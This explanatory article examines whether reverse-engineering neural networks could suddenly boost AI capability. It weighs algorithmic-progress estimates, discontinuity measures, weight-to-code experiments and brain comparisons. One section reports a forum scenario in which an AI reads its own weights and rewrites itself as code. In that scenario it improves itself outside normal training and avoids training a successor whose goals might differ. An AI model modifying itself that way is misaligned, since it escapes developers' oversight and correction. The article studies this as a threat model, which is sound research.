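# Would designing AI from an understanding of neural networks cause a sudden jump in capability?

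## What counts as a sudden jump in AI capability

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build their AI systems by training neural networks. A neural network is a very large mathematical function. It uses many layers of multiplication and addition to turn an input, such as the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Its behavior depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers.

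Training begins with random weights, so the first outputs are nonsense. The training program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the correct answer, and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have brought the output closer. It then shifts every weight a little in the better direction and moves on to the next example. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of networks, described this in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin as telling the network, "Be a bit more like this data point next time".

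Engineers write the training program, choose the network's general layout (its architecture) and select the data, but nobody writes the steps by which the finished network translates a paragraph or finds a bug in a program. Those steps form in the weights during training because they reduce the network's errors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described such systems as "grown more than they are built". A tax program, by contrast, applies a rule because a programmer typed it, and an engineer who wants the program to run faster can read the code and rewrite it.

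Interpretability research explains what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal workings. Its most ambitious aim is to recover the algorithm in the weights in a form that a person can follow. Researchers have done this for some very small networks. One that had learned to add numbers on a clock face used a method based on rotations, which differs from the one taught in school. People or machines could in principle clean up a recovered algorithm and write it down themselves. The result would be designed AI, meaning a system whose algorithms someone chose and wrote because they understood them.

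Some researchers fear that trained networks run their algorithms very inefficiently, and that anyone who understood those algorithms could rewrite them and get far more capability from the same computers almost at once. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute urged researchers to keep private any findings that could significantly advance the frontier.

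Others expect understanding to arrive in pieces, each bringing a modest engineering gain that developers soon combine with larger training runs. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives this view some support. The research group found no convincing reason to expect a large jump on the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas), though it considers the question open.

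These positions differ over how big a gain would be and how quickly it would come, and comparing them takes a unit.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Compute is the quantity of arithmetic that a computer performs to train or run a model. Algorithmic progress is an improvement in methods that gives the same performance for less compute, or better performance for the same compute. By the definition that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, adopted, one algorithm is twice as good as another if it reaches the same test result with half the compute. Multiplying the two quantities gives effective compute:

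effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency here is relative to a fixed earlier date, when it equals 1. If a laboratory trains on the same machines as last year, but its new methods need only a third as much compute as before for the same result, its effective compute has tripled.

Ho and colleagues applied the formula to the years from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute for training grew about a million-fold and algorithms contributed a factor of about 22,000, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. They warned that the 22,000 comes from extending a trend line, and that no pair of models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000×. For current growth, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies 1.5× a year for better hardware, 2.5× for larger investment and 3× for algorithms, and rounds the product down to 10× a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)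 estimates faster growth in physical compute, at about 5× a year for the most compute-intensive models.

The formula treats algorithms and compute as separate factors, but they are not quite separate. Tom Cunningham and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that researchers rarely observe algorithmic progress directly and instead infer it from the growth in capability that compute does not explain. The paper also gives an extreme alternative, in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and compute. If compute is 100, raising algorithmic quality from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing unless compute grows too.

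The efficiency gained from better algorithms can depend on the scale of training. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), estimate a total efficiency gain of roughly 3,360× for language models at the large scales of 2023. For tiny training runs of 10^16 operations, they find that a decade of algorithmic progress may have brought only a 20× gain, less than the 32× from hardware. A claim that a new algorithm is "100 times more efficient" therefore means little without the scale at which the gain was measured.

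### How fast algorithms already improve

Whether a gain is surprising depends on the usual pace, and researchers disagree about the usual pace.

The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues remains the common reference point, although its data end in 2023. They collected 231 language models tested on standard bodies of text, and fitted an equation that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and its publication date. They estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7× reduction in compute each year, or roughly 3×, with an interval of about 1.8× to 6.3×. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from text, and leaves out later fine-tuning and prompting techniques.

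A different method gives a higher figure. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They estimated how much extra compute improves capability from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a training recipe. They attributed the rest of the improvement to algorithms. Their central estimate is that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls 6× each year, with a range of 1× to 50×. Much of the spread comes from the Llama 3.1 generation, which implies 20× a year, while Llama 2 implies 4×. The team was suspicious of the higher number but had no strong reason to exclude it.

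The newest estimate is lower again. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) pooled four earlier results into a rate of about 2.5× a year, with a range of roughly 1.5× to 7.5×. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. That cost fell 3.2× a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. The lowest of the four inputs, 1.09× a year, counts only innovations that help equally at every scale. The pooled rate is a compromise because it combines running costs with training costs, and Tadepalli stresses that the sources differ by an order of magnitude. *The Closing Window* (2026) quotes published estimates from 3× to 60×.

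The central figures, then, lie between about 2.5× and 6× a year, and the true rate could plausibly fall outside that band.

### Turning a gain into years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would expect from extrapolation. Its size is how many years early the progress came. A moderate discontinuity equals 10 to 100 years of past progress in one step, and a large one at least 100. The group calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it. It applied these definitions to 38 trends, from ship sizes to explosives.

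In an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development reaches 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. Because of this subtraction, a field that makes no progress for a century and then catches up with its earlier trend all at once has had no discontinuity by this definition.

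Algorithmic efficiency grows by multiplication, so the conversion uses logarithms:

years of progress = ln(gain) ÷ ln(yearly rate)

At a growth rate of 3× a year, a one-off gain of 1.3× equals ln(1.3) ÷ ln(3) = 0.24 years of progress, or about three months. The table shows the same calculation for other gains and rates. It leaves out the deduction for elapsed time, which is small when developers release leading models every few months.

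| Trend that serves as the yardstick | 1.3× gain | 10× gain | 1,000× gain | Gain needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, 2.5× a year (Tadepalli) | 3.4 months | 2.5 years | 7.5 years | about 9,500× |
| Algorithms, 3× a year (Ho and colleagues, 2024, rounded) | 2.9 months | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | about 59,000× |
| Algorithms, 6× a year (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 1.8 months | 1.3 years | 3.9 years | about 60 million× |
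| Effective compute, 10× a year (*From AGI to ASI*) | 1.4 months | 1 year | 3 years | 10 billion× |

The last row is included because capability depends on total effective compute, and algorithms are only part of that. A given algorithmic gain is therefore smaller relative to progress from all sources than relative to algorithmic progress alone.

Google researchers introduced the transformer, the architecture most of today's language models use, in 2017. Ho and colleagues estimate that it was equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.2 (with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years at the rate of progress they estimate. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the logarithmic gain at 2023 scale to the move to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network. That implies a factor of around 350, or 5.3 years of progress at 3× a year. They also conclude that progress has come in rarer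 and larger steps than a smooth curve suggests. Even by their much higher estimate, the biggest single step in the recent history of language models falls well short of a moderate discontinuity.

An efficiency gain can also be roughly converted into a gain in capability. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models have been gaining about 0.55 units a year. By their average estimate of how capability rises with compute, a 1,000× increase in effective compute adds about 1.16 units. That is slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or about two years of frontier progress. This assumes that the same proportional increase in compute adds the same amount of capability at every scale, which they lacked the data to test in detail.

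### Where the measure falls short

If algorithms were already improving 3× a year, a sudden 1,000× improvement would not count as even a moderate discontinuity by the definitions above. Yet it would give a company the equivalent of more than four years of growth in physical training compute, at the 5× a year in the *International AI Safety Report*, without any new data centres that others could notice. If the improvement carried a model past a dangerous threshold, such as the ability to run a serious cyberattack unaided, it would matter very little that the trend would have reached that threshold six years later.

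Measuring jumps in years of progress is similarly insensitive for past AI advances. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 and turned the field towards deep learning, was not a ten-year discontinuity in error rates when AI Impacts compared it with the previous two years of the contest. The ratings of the best chess programs also contained no ten-year discontinuity between 1984 and 2018. When the trend is slow, a much smaller gain can qualify. A gain of only 2.5× would count as a ten-year jump against the trend of 1.09× a year for innovations that help at every scale. It is safer to give both the multiple and the number of years, and to say which trend the years refer to.

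People also use "sudden" for three separate things. The first is a break in the trend, as when efficiency has been improving 3× a year and a single release brings 1,000×. The second is a trend that is fast but continuous. If AI systems took over much of the research and algorithms came to improve 3× every month, the same 1,000× would arrive in a little over six months, but each month would look much like the one before. The third is a short calendar time between two levels of ability, such as matching human experts and far surpassing them. That time can be short without a break or an unusually fast trend. If the gap between the levels were worth only 3× in efficiency, the ordinary trend would close it in a year. Much of the long-running debate about takeoff speed concerns calendar time, while the AI Impacts measure concerns breaks in the trend.

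Whether a gain is a break or a fast trend affects how people can respond to it. A break may give one developer a lead that competitors and governments could not have anticipated, while a fast trend gives them warning but perhaps too little time to act on it. Interpretability could in principle produce a break if one finding made it possible to remove most of the waste in trained networks, or a faster trend if many small findings came at an increasing rate.

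It is hard to tell a sudden jump from a lasting acceleration while it is happening. AI Impacts generally treats a faster pace as a new trend from its third data point, so it soon stops counting a lasting acceleration as a series of jumps. Ho and colleagues found a possible change of pace in their 2025 data. The frontier gained 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. They think reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, probably explain much of the recent speed, although the change in their data comes some months before the first of those models appeared. In simulations, their method could detect a doubling of pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulated histories with no acceleration.

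## The argument that full understanding would release a sudden gain

The fear that interpretability could cause a jump in capability rests on four claims:

1. Trained networks contain algorithms that people or AI systems can recover from the weights.
2. Those algorithms would run far more efficiently if someone rewrote them.
3. The hardware to run the rewritten algorithms at scale already exists.
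4. The gain would arrive in one step.

A sudden jump requires all four conditions. If researchers recover the algorithms but the rewritten versions save only 1.3×, the gain equals about three months of ordinary progress. If rewriting eventually saves 1,000× but the savings come from many findings spread over a decade, they average about 2× a year, which is slower than algorithms already improve.

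Different evidence bears on each claim:

| Claim | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|
| People or AI systems can recover the algorithms | Attempts to reverse-engineer networks, from toy models to current ones |
| Rewriting saves a lot | Operation counts for recovered algorithms, measurements of how much data weights store, and estimates of how far software is from its limits |
| The hardware exists | How well rewritten code would run on AI chips, and how developers have combined new algorithms with larger training runs |
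| The gain comes in one step | The value of partial understanding, the gains that interpretability has produced so far, and the record of jumps in other technologies |

### Who makes the argument

Soares makes only part of this argument. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he calls interpretability some of the best research that many people can pursue in small steps, and he wants the field to grow. But he expects that by the time researchers understand AI systems well enough to make a real difference to safety, they will have come across serious improvements in capability, and he wants them to be working in private before then.

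In 2023 he guessed that the field was not close to such insights. He accepted that secrecy slows research, and thought it much more important that people who work directly on capability keep their results private. He proposed a network across organizations whose members would share findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance the frontier. He did not estimate how large the improvements would be or claim they would come all at once.

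The remaining steps of the argument appear in *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, a May 2023 post on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate the risks of AI. The post describes a hypothetical future AI that is good enough at interpretability to work out the algorithms by which it thinks. The AI rewrites those algorithms as ordinary code, replaces parts of its network with that code, and from then on improves itself by editing the code.

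The speed in this scenario comes from skipping training. A company that wants a better neural network today usually has to pay for another long training run. The imagined AI needs only its weights and "pen and paper", so the author expects it to escape the limits on compute and data that hold back training. It also avoids the risk that a newly trained successor would have different goals, which might deter an AI from training one. The author recommends that laboratories never let an advanced AI study its own weights.

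Some of the assumptions listed in the post match the four claims above. The author assumes that networks can be turned into algorithms, that algorithms are easier to reason about than weights, and that the ceiling on intelligence is much higher than deep learning can reach. The author also assumes that algorithms recovered from a network would run efficiently enough on available hardware, and calls this "maybe my shakiest hypothesis". GPUs, the chips that run most neural networks, already multiply matrices very efficiently, so the recovered algorithms might have little advantage over the network they replace.

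The author also disclaims expertise in neural networks. Still, in *All of __RicG__'s Comments + Replies*, a page of the same author's forum comments, __RicG__ suggests that converting a network into algorithms might bring a dangerous improvement in speed and cost, "probably even starting from GPT-3", a model from 2020.

A third 2023 source, the talk *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety*, makes a broader but less detailed prediction. The speaker expected most work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's algorithms, to increase capability and little of it to improve oversight.

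### Addition on a clock face

The self-rewriting post supports the idea that networks waste computation with the example of a network that adds numbers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this network, a small transformer, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. It learned addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock 100 + 50 gives 37, because the count returns to zero at 113.

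The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It first memorized those pairs and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, so it must have learned a general method. Nanda and colleagues worked out this three-step method from the weights.

The network first turns each number into an angle. For a number a it produces cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a fixed whole number called a frequency. It does the same for b.

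Next it adds the two angles with the identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every candidate answer c, from 0 to 112, a score of cos(w(a+b−c)). The correct answer gets the highest score, 1.

One frequency is not enough to pick out the answer reliably. With k = 14, a candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. At k = 35, the candidate that is wrong by 8 scores −0.99, so its total is lower than the correct answer's. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, and when they removed all the others, it did slightly better than before.

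The published architecture allows a rough count of the work. The network represents each input symbol as 128 numbers. An attention layer brings information from the three input symbols (a, b and the equals sign) to the position where the answer appears. A second layer expands the 128 numbers to 512 and shrinks them back, and a last matrix converts them into 113 scores. Counting only the multiplications needed at the answer position gives:

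| Part of the network | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Attention layer | 131,840 |
| Expansion to 512 numbers and back | 131,072 |
| Scores for the 113 candidates | 14,464 |
| Total | 277,376 |

A programmer would add a and b, check whether the sum is at least 113, and subtract 113 if it is. That takes two or three operations, roughly 100,000 times fewer than the network uses. Algorithmic progress of 3× a year would take about ten and a half years to produce the same reduction. If the computation needed for every ability of a large language model shrank by as much, the result would be a discontinuity even by AI Impacts' demanding definition.

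Understanding the network accounts for only part of this saving. Writing out the network's own method, with its five frequencies and a table of sines and cosines, would take 20 multiplications for the angles and 1,130 for the scores, about 240 times fewer than the network performs. The rest of the saving, a factor of several hundred, comes from replacing that method with the ordinary rule for addition, which programmers already knew and could have used without looking inside the network. The example therefore shows that a trained network can be extremely wasteful on a task that people already know how to program. Nobody has such a program for most of what a language model does.

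### Whether researchers can recover the algorithms

Modular addition is still one of the most completely understood cases, but even there networks do not always learn the same algorithm. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes earlier work which found that some networks learn a different algorithm, nicknamed "pizza", and that one network can run several algorithms in parallel.

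Multiplication modulo 113 took longer to explain. Earlier analyses used the mathematical tool that had worked for addition, and the network's internal structure was hard to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) used a version of the tool suited to multiplication, and the structure looked simple. The network uses logarithms to convert multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. This supports the claim that networks contain algorithms that people can find, but finding this one required guessing the right mathematics, even though mathematicians understand the task completely.

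AI systems can now do some of this reading themselves. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, along with the game's rules and source code. The models could not run the network, but each translated it into a Python program in a few minutes. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested.

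That network was unusually easy to read because Astra had written its weights directly instead of training them. Astra planned a strategy and encoded it as a set of on/off switches, which left only 815 of the 20,486 weights nonzero, whereas training makes nearly all of a network's weights nonzero. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games of their own, Astra recovered where objects sit on the board but mostly missed how the games work, such as what each action does.

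Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found similar limits in trained image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Claude Opus 5.5 received every weight as text and had no tools. It calculated accurately on the first and last layers, and correctly inferred, for example, that one network had been through only about three training updates. But Ahmed found no sign that it followed the computation from input to output. It often relied instead on what it knew about well-known image datasets, and it mistook a satellite-photograph classifier for an animal classifier. When Ahmed reordered the output labels of another network, the model still grouped related outputs correctly but misnamed them. Most of these tests were single runs with one model, and a model that could run the networks would presumably do better. Even so, the classifiers were millions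 of times smaller than a frontier language model.

Another approach is to change the network so that it is easier to translate. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts readable, verifiable programs, but from a special architecture, the Discrete Transformer. For ordinary large models, the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists two open problems: making the methods work at frontier scale, and finding out whether people could understand the result.

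It is also unclear when a network would count as fully understood. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers in mechanistic interpretability do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. According to the 2023 talk, an advanced AI would learn while it runs and keep much of its thinking in its surroundings, so a complete account of its weights would still leave out part of how it works.

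### Which abilities would shrink into code

If someone could fully understand a large model, the size of the gain would depend on how many of its abilities resemble modular addition.

Seth Herd, who said he had spent a couple of decades working with neural networks and thinking about how they perform human cognition, replied to the self-rewriting post's author. He agreed that arithmetic in a network is wildly inefficient, but he regarded it as one end of a spectrum, with planning nearer the other end. He thinks that people plan by searching through possible steps, and that the search procedure itself would fit in a short program. The search works well only because a person has good estimates of which steps are relevant and which are likely to succeed. Those estimates come from large networks of learned associations, which Herd saw no efficient way to compress into an algorithm. He expected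 the same of perception and of writing poems.

The author answered with an analogy to evolution. Steel bones would be stronger, but evolution cannot produce them, because no series of small changes leads from bone to steel with a useful animal at every stage. Training also changes a network in small steps, so it would also miss any design that cannot be reached gradually. A designer who understood the problem could build such a design directly. On this view, the large networks of associations that Herd described may be a poor substitute for something nobody has thought of. The author acknowledged that nothing people had coded by hand came close even to GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

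Both sides were relying on intuition in 2023, but the results of Goworek and colleagues now give each some support. Astra's handwritten Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. The best comparable network in the original experiment, which MIT researchers had trained for 500 million steps, scored 25. Ordinary Python programs did better still. Training seems to have missed a compact design. However, the trained network was probably a weak baseline, because other researchers have reported scores near 680 from better-tuned training on a similar version of the game.

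Handwritten digits gave the opposite result. Astra wrote a network to recognize them from its general knowledge of what digits look like, and its three attempts averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit reached 82%, and a trained network of the same shape reached 97%. A few rules are enough to play Breakout, but nobody knows a short set of rules that recognizes digits as well as a trained network does. Astra had only one reply and could not see the images or study the trained network, so the test doesn't show whether someone who fully understood that network could write a shorter version.

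### How much of a model is stored data

Some of what a model contains cannot become a short algorithm because it is data. The year a particular university opened does not follow from any rule, so a system must store it to recall it.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a transformer can store. They trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model could predict them only by memorizing them. As they added more sequences, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights could hold at most about 450 gigabytes.

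This is a ceiling and does not measure how much of a real model is data. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorized until they were full, then began to replace memorized detail with general patterns. The ceiling also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar test to its own family of transformers and found about 0.8 bits per weight, or roughly 100 gigabytes for the same trillion weights.

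Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested whether newer models store facts more compactly. Li asked models 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure. Across 93 models of known size, scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights. Among 100 models with known release dates, Li found that newer models did not score significantly higher than older models of the same size. In skills such as reasoning and following instructions, however, capability per weight has doubled about every three and a half months, according to an estimate Li cites.

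Facts and skills are not perfectly separate inside a network. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, developed a method to find and remove the parts of the weights that hold memorized material. The edited models became worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, but they kept their general logical reasoning and could still answer factual questions when given the relevant text. Arithmetic, the ability that would gain most from conversion into code, thus seems to depend on the same kind of narrow, specialized structure as memory for facts.

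These results only partly limit the claim about efficiency, because stored facts set a minimum size for a model but need not make it slow. A computer can look up one entry in a large database with very little work. Some current models, called mixture-of-experts models, already exploit this by using only a fraction of their weights for each word they process, and Li found that factual knowledge follows the total number of weights more closely than the number in use. A rewritten system could therefore keep its facts in cheap storage and still run much faster.

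The obstacle Herd described is harder to get around, because a planner may need its learned associations at every step. No one has published a measurement of how much of a large model's computation goes to using such associations. That share largely determines how much of the possible improvement in AI software could come from understanding neural networks, though the total possible improvement is a separate estimate.

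### Learning, hardware and the single step

Herd also objected that a rewritten algorithm loses the ability to keep learning. Engineers can train a network further on new data by the same process that created it, but someone has to revise a program by hand. Herd thought learning was at least as important as speed, and the loss matters most for new problems. Arithmetic is again an exception, because nobody needs to learn more about how to add. The author replied that the post was about the algorithms that networks learn, and left better ways to learn for another time. In the imagined scenario, an AI that could redesign its own code might do the revising, but it would have to rediscover by reasoning what training now extracts from data.

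Researchers may be able to use an interpretability finding while keeping the network trainable. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) takes the circular method recovered from modular addition and builds its geometry into the architecture before training starts. The aim is to keep the network from memorizing, so that it generalizes without the usual long delay. This use of a finding would reduce the compute needed for training without turning the network into code. The test covered only toy arithmetic, where researchers knew the right geometry in advance.

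A company that can run a large network already has enough hardware to run a replacement that needs less computation, so it could benefit as soon as the better algorithm became known. Such a gain is called an algorithmic overhang. It is unclear how large the speedup would be on that hardware. GPUs are fast because they apply the same operation to many numbers at once, and they run code full of conditions and lookups inefficiently. If a rewritten algorithm needed 1,000 times fewer operations but the GPU performed each one 100 times more slowly, the net gain would be 10×.

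The claim that the gain would come in a single step is the least developed part of the argument, even in the post that depends on it most. Its author thinks that an AI capable of the work might need a couple of years of research to understand its own workings thoroughly, although danger could arise along the way. The author then expects capability to accelerate for a good while until it meets diminishing returns or hardware limits, which is closer to a very fast trend than a sudden jump. The author also allows for an AI that rewrites some parts of itself and leaves the rest as a network, which makes the scenario more plausible but the jump smaller. If the parts left alone take up half the computation, replacing everything else with code that needed no computation would only double overall efficiency.

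Commenters on Soares's post disagreed about how such gains would arrive. One compared interpretability to cars, guns and software libraries, which improved through thousands of small changes by the people who used them. This commenter thought widely shared interpretability tools would probably speed up AI capabilities, but would accept six months of acceleration over five years in return for tools that let everyone look inside their models. Another relayed the argument that trial and error becomes more expensive as models grow, so developers may turn to interpretability for ideas they once found by experiment. If so, more of the ordinary progress in algorithms would come from interpretability, but no single finding would have to be larger.

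## How much efficiency is left to find in AI software

Understanding neural networks cannot make software more efficient than the best possible algorithm. The jump could therefore be only modest if that algorithm were ten times as efficient as today's, but it could be far larger if the algorithm were a trillion times as efficient.

Nobody knows the best possible algorithm, so researchers estimate indirectly how far current software falls short of it. Most start with the human brain, which shows that a physical system can learn to do science or run a business with limited computation. They compare the efficiency of AI systems with that of the brain, then guess how much more efficient than the brain software could become.

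### The brain as a benchmark

To compare AI with the brain, researchers usually count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The brain does not work in FLOP, so they ask how many a computer would need to do what a brain does.

Joseph Carlsmith wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from advanced AI. He consulted more than 30 experts and relied mainly on estimates of the arithmetic needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. The estimates he found plausible range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He gave less weight to estimates that take the computation used by software roughly imitating one part of the brain, such as the visual cortex, and scale it up to the whole brain.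 He based an upper limit on the brain's energy supply and Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, with a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He called the calculations rough and noted that neuroscientists have no consensus. His figures assume that someone has the right software, which may be very hard to create. The minimum could be lower, since the most efficient way to do what people do may not resemble the brain at all.

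The estimate changes when memory is counted instead of compute. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Jacob Cannell says a high-end AI chip performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so a single chip would match Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. But Cannell also estimates that the brain stores about 10 terabytes, while the chip holds 100 gigabytes, so it would take about 100 chips to hold as much information as a brain.

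### Running, training and data

Whether AI looks wasteful beside the brain depends on which cost one compares.

Suppose a language model uses 100 billion weights for each word it writes. Each weight takes part in at least one multiplication and one addition, so a word takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP. At ten words a second, the model needs 2 × 10^12 FLOP per second, 500 times less than Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. This comparison overstates the model's efficiency relative to the brain, because a brain also sees, moves a body and keeps learning while it talks.

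Learning costs far more than running. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times more. For a human equivalent, one can multiply the brain's speed by the time it spends learning. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds:

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Carlsmith's range of speeds gives a human figure of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. Cannell guesses that OpenAI used about 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, ten times the central human figure. Because GPT-4 also fell short of people in many abilities, that ratio probably understates the gap. Newer models use much more compute. If the largest training runs have grown 5× a year, the rate in the *International AI Safety Report*, since GPT-4's release in March 2023, they would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, roughly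 3,000 times the central human figure.

The gap in data is larger still. A person who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 350 million words in 32 years. A model trained on ten trillion words would read nearly 30,000 times as many. Both word counts are illustrative, but Cannell agrees that language models learn from orders of magnitude more data than people do. Game-playing programs also train on far more than a person could. Carlsmith notes that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind, played 4.9 million games against itself in training. Someone who played ten games a day for 40 years would play 146,000.

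| Comparison | Human brain | AI system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 10^15 FLOP per second | 2 × 10^12 (illustrative model) | The AI uses 500 times less |
| Training | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 (GPT-4, Cannell's guess) | The AI uses 10 times more |
| Words met in learning | 350 million (illustrative) | 10 trillion (illustrative) | The AI uses nearly 30,000 times more |

These answers differ partly because a learner can substitute computation for data. By the table's figures, the brain uses about 3 × 10^15 FLOP for each word it encounters, while GPT-4's training used about 10^12. An algorithm that learned from as few words as a person might need thousands of times more computation per word than GPT-4, in which case it would save data but not compute. The human figures also leave out what people learn from sight and touch, and the brain structure they are born with, which evolved over hundreds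 of millions of years.

Whether interpretability could cause a sudden jump in capability depends partly on whether it makes networks more efficient to run or to train. Rewriting the algorithms inside a trained network first reduces the compute needed to run it. Comparison with the brain gives little evidence that running networks wastes compute, although the modular addition network shows that the waste can be enormous on some tasks. The brain's advantage is clearer in learning. Reverse-engineering a trained network mostly reveals what its learning algorithm found, so finding a better way to learn would require applying those findings to training, as researchers did with modular addition.

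### Whether the brain is already close to the limit

If evolution has already found something near the best possible algorithm, AI developers can catch up with the brain but cannot go far beyond it with software alone. Cannell defends a version of this view in a post responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects AI to pass human ability very suddenly and by a wide margin.

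Yudkowsky believes that the brain's software is less than 1% as efficient as the theoretical maximum. He points out that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the laws of physics require. He also argues that neurons are so slow that the brain has to do many things at once, while a chip can perform a billion operations in sequence each second. Some tasks take far fewer operations when done in sequence.

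Cannell replies that if the brain handles 10^14 signals between neurons each second on 10 watts, each signal uses 10^-13 joules. A millionfold improvement would reduce that to 10^-19 joules, which is below what Cannell considers the practical minimum for reliable conventional computation. Computers that avoid erasing information could in theory use less than this minimum, but he expects them to be much larger, slower or more fragile. This argument covers only the brain's hardware, which could be excellent even if the software it runs is poor.

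His answer about sequential steps bears more directly on algorithms. A large chip has almost 100 billion transistors, and a program that performs one operation at a time leaves nearly all of them idle. The chip could perform tens of thousands, or perhaps hundreds of thousands, of simple arithmetic operations at once. Fast software therefore has to do many things in parallel, as neural networks do.

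On software, Cannell argues from two long searches. Over hundreds of millions of years, evolution produced similar solutions in the brains of separate lineages. Human researchers then copied or rediscovered the same general solution, which is to learn a model of the world with a neural network. A design thousands of times better would have to be so hard to find that both searches missed it. It would also have to work on every kind of problem and run well on chips that companies now optimize for neural networks. Cannell thinks each further year of smooth progress makes such a design less likely to exist.

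He draws a parallel with video games, where programmers took only a few years to use nearly everything each new generation of hardware could offer. No programmer, however clever, could run a modern game engine on an old Atari console. This parallel is weaker than the argument from evolution. Game programmers know what the picture should look like and how fast the hardware is, so they can tell fairly well when little improvement remains. AI researchers have no comparable way to tell how close an algorithm is to the best possible one.

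In a footnote, Cannell says he has found potential for perhaps a few orders of magnitude of improvement in software, and he expects developers to need much of that just to build powerful AGI. A commenter on his post expected software to improve by about one to three orders of magnitude before progress had to wait for new hardware. The commenter still found this alarming, and worried about a gain of around 100× within 6 to 12 months as AI systems helped to improve their successors. At 3× a year, a 100× gain would take a little over four years.

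Another commenter asked how software could be near its limit when Einstein achieved so much more in science than an average person with a brain of about the same size. Cannell replied that fame exaggerates differences in ability, because the first person to make a discovery gets most of the credit. He added that around 100 billion people have lived, and that he saw no sign of anyone ten times as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. This is some evidence of a limit on what human genes and education can produce, but it doesn't cover designs that human genes cannot produce, which are the ones that matter for AI.

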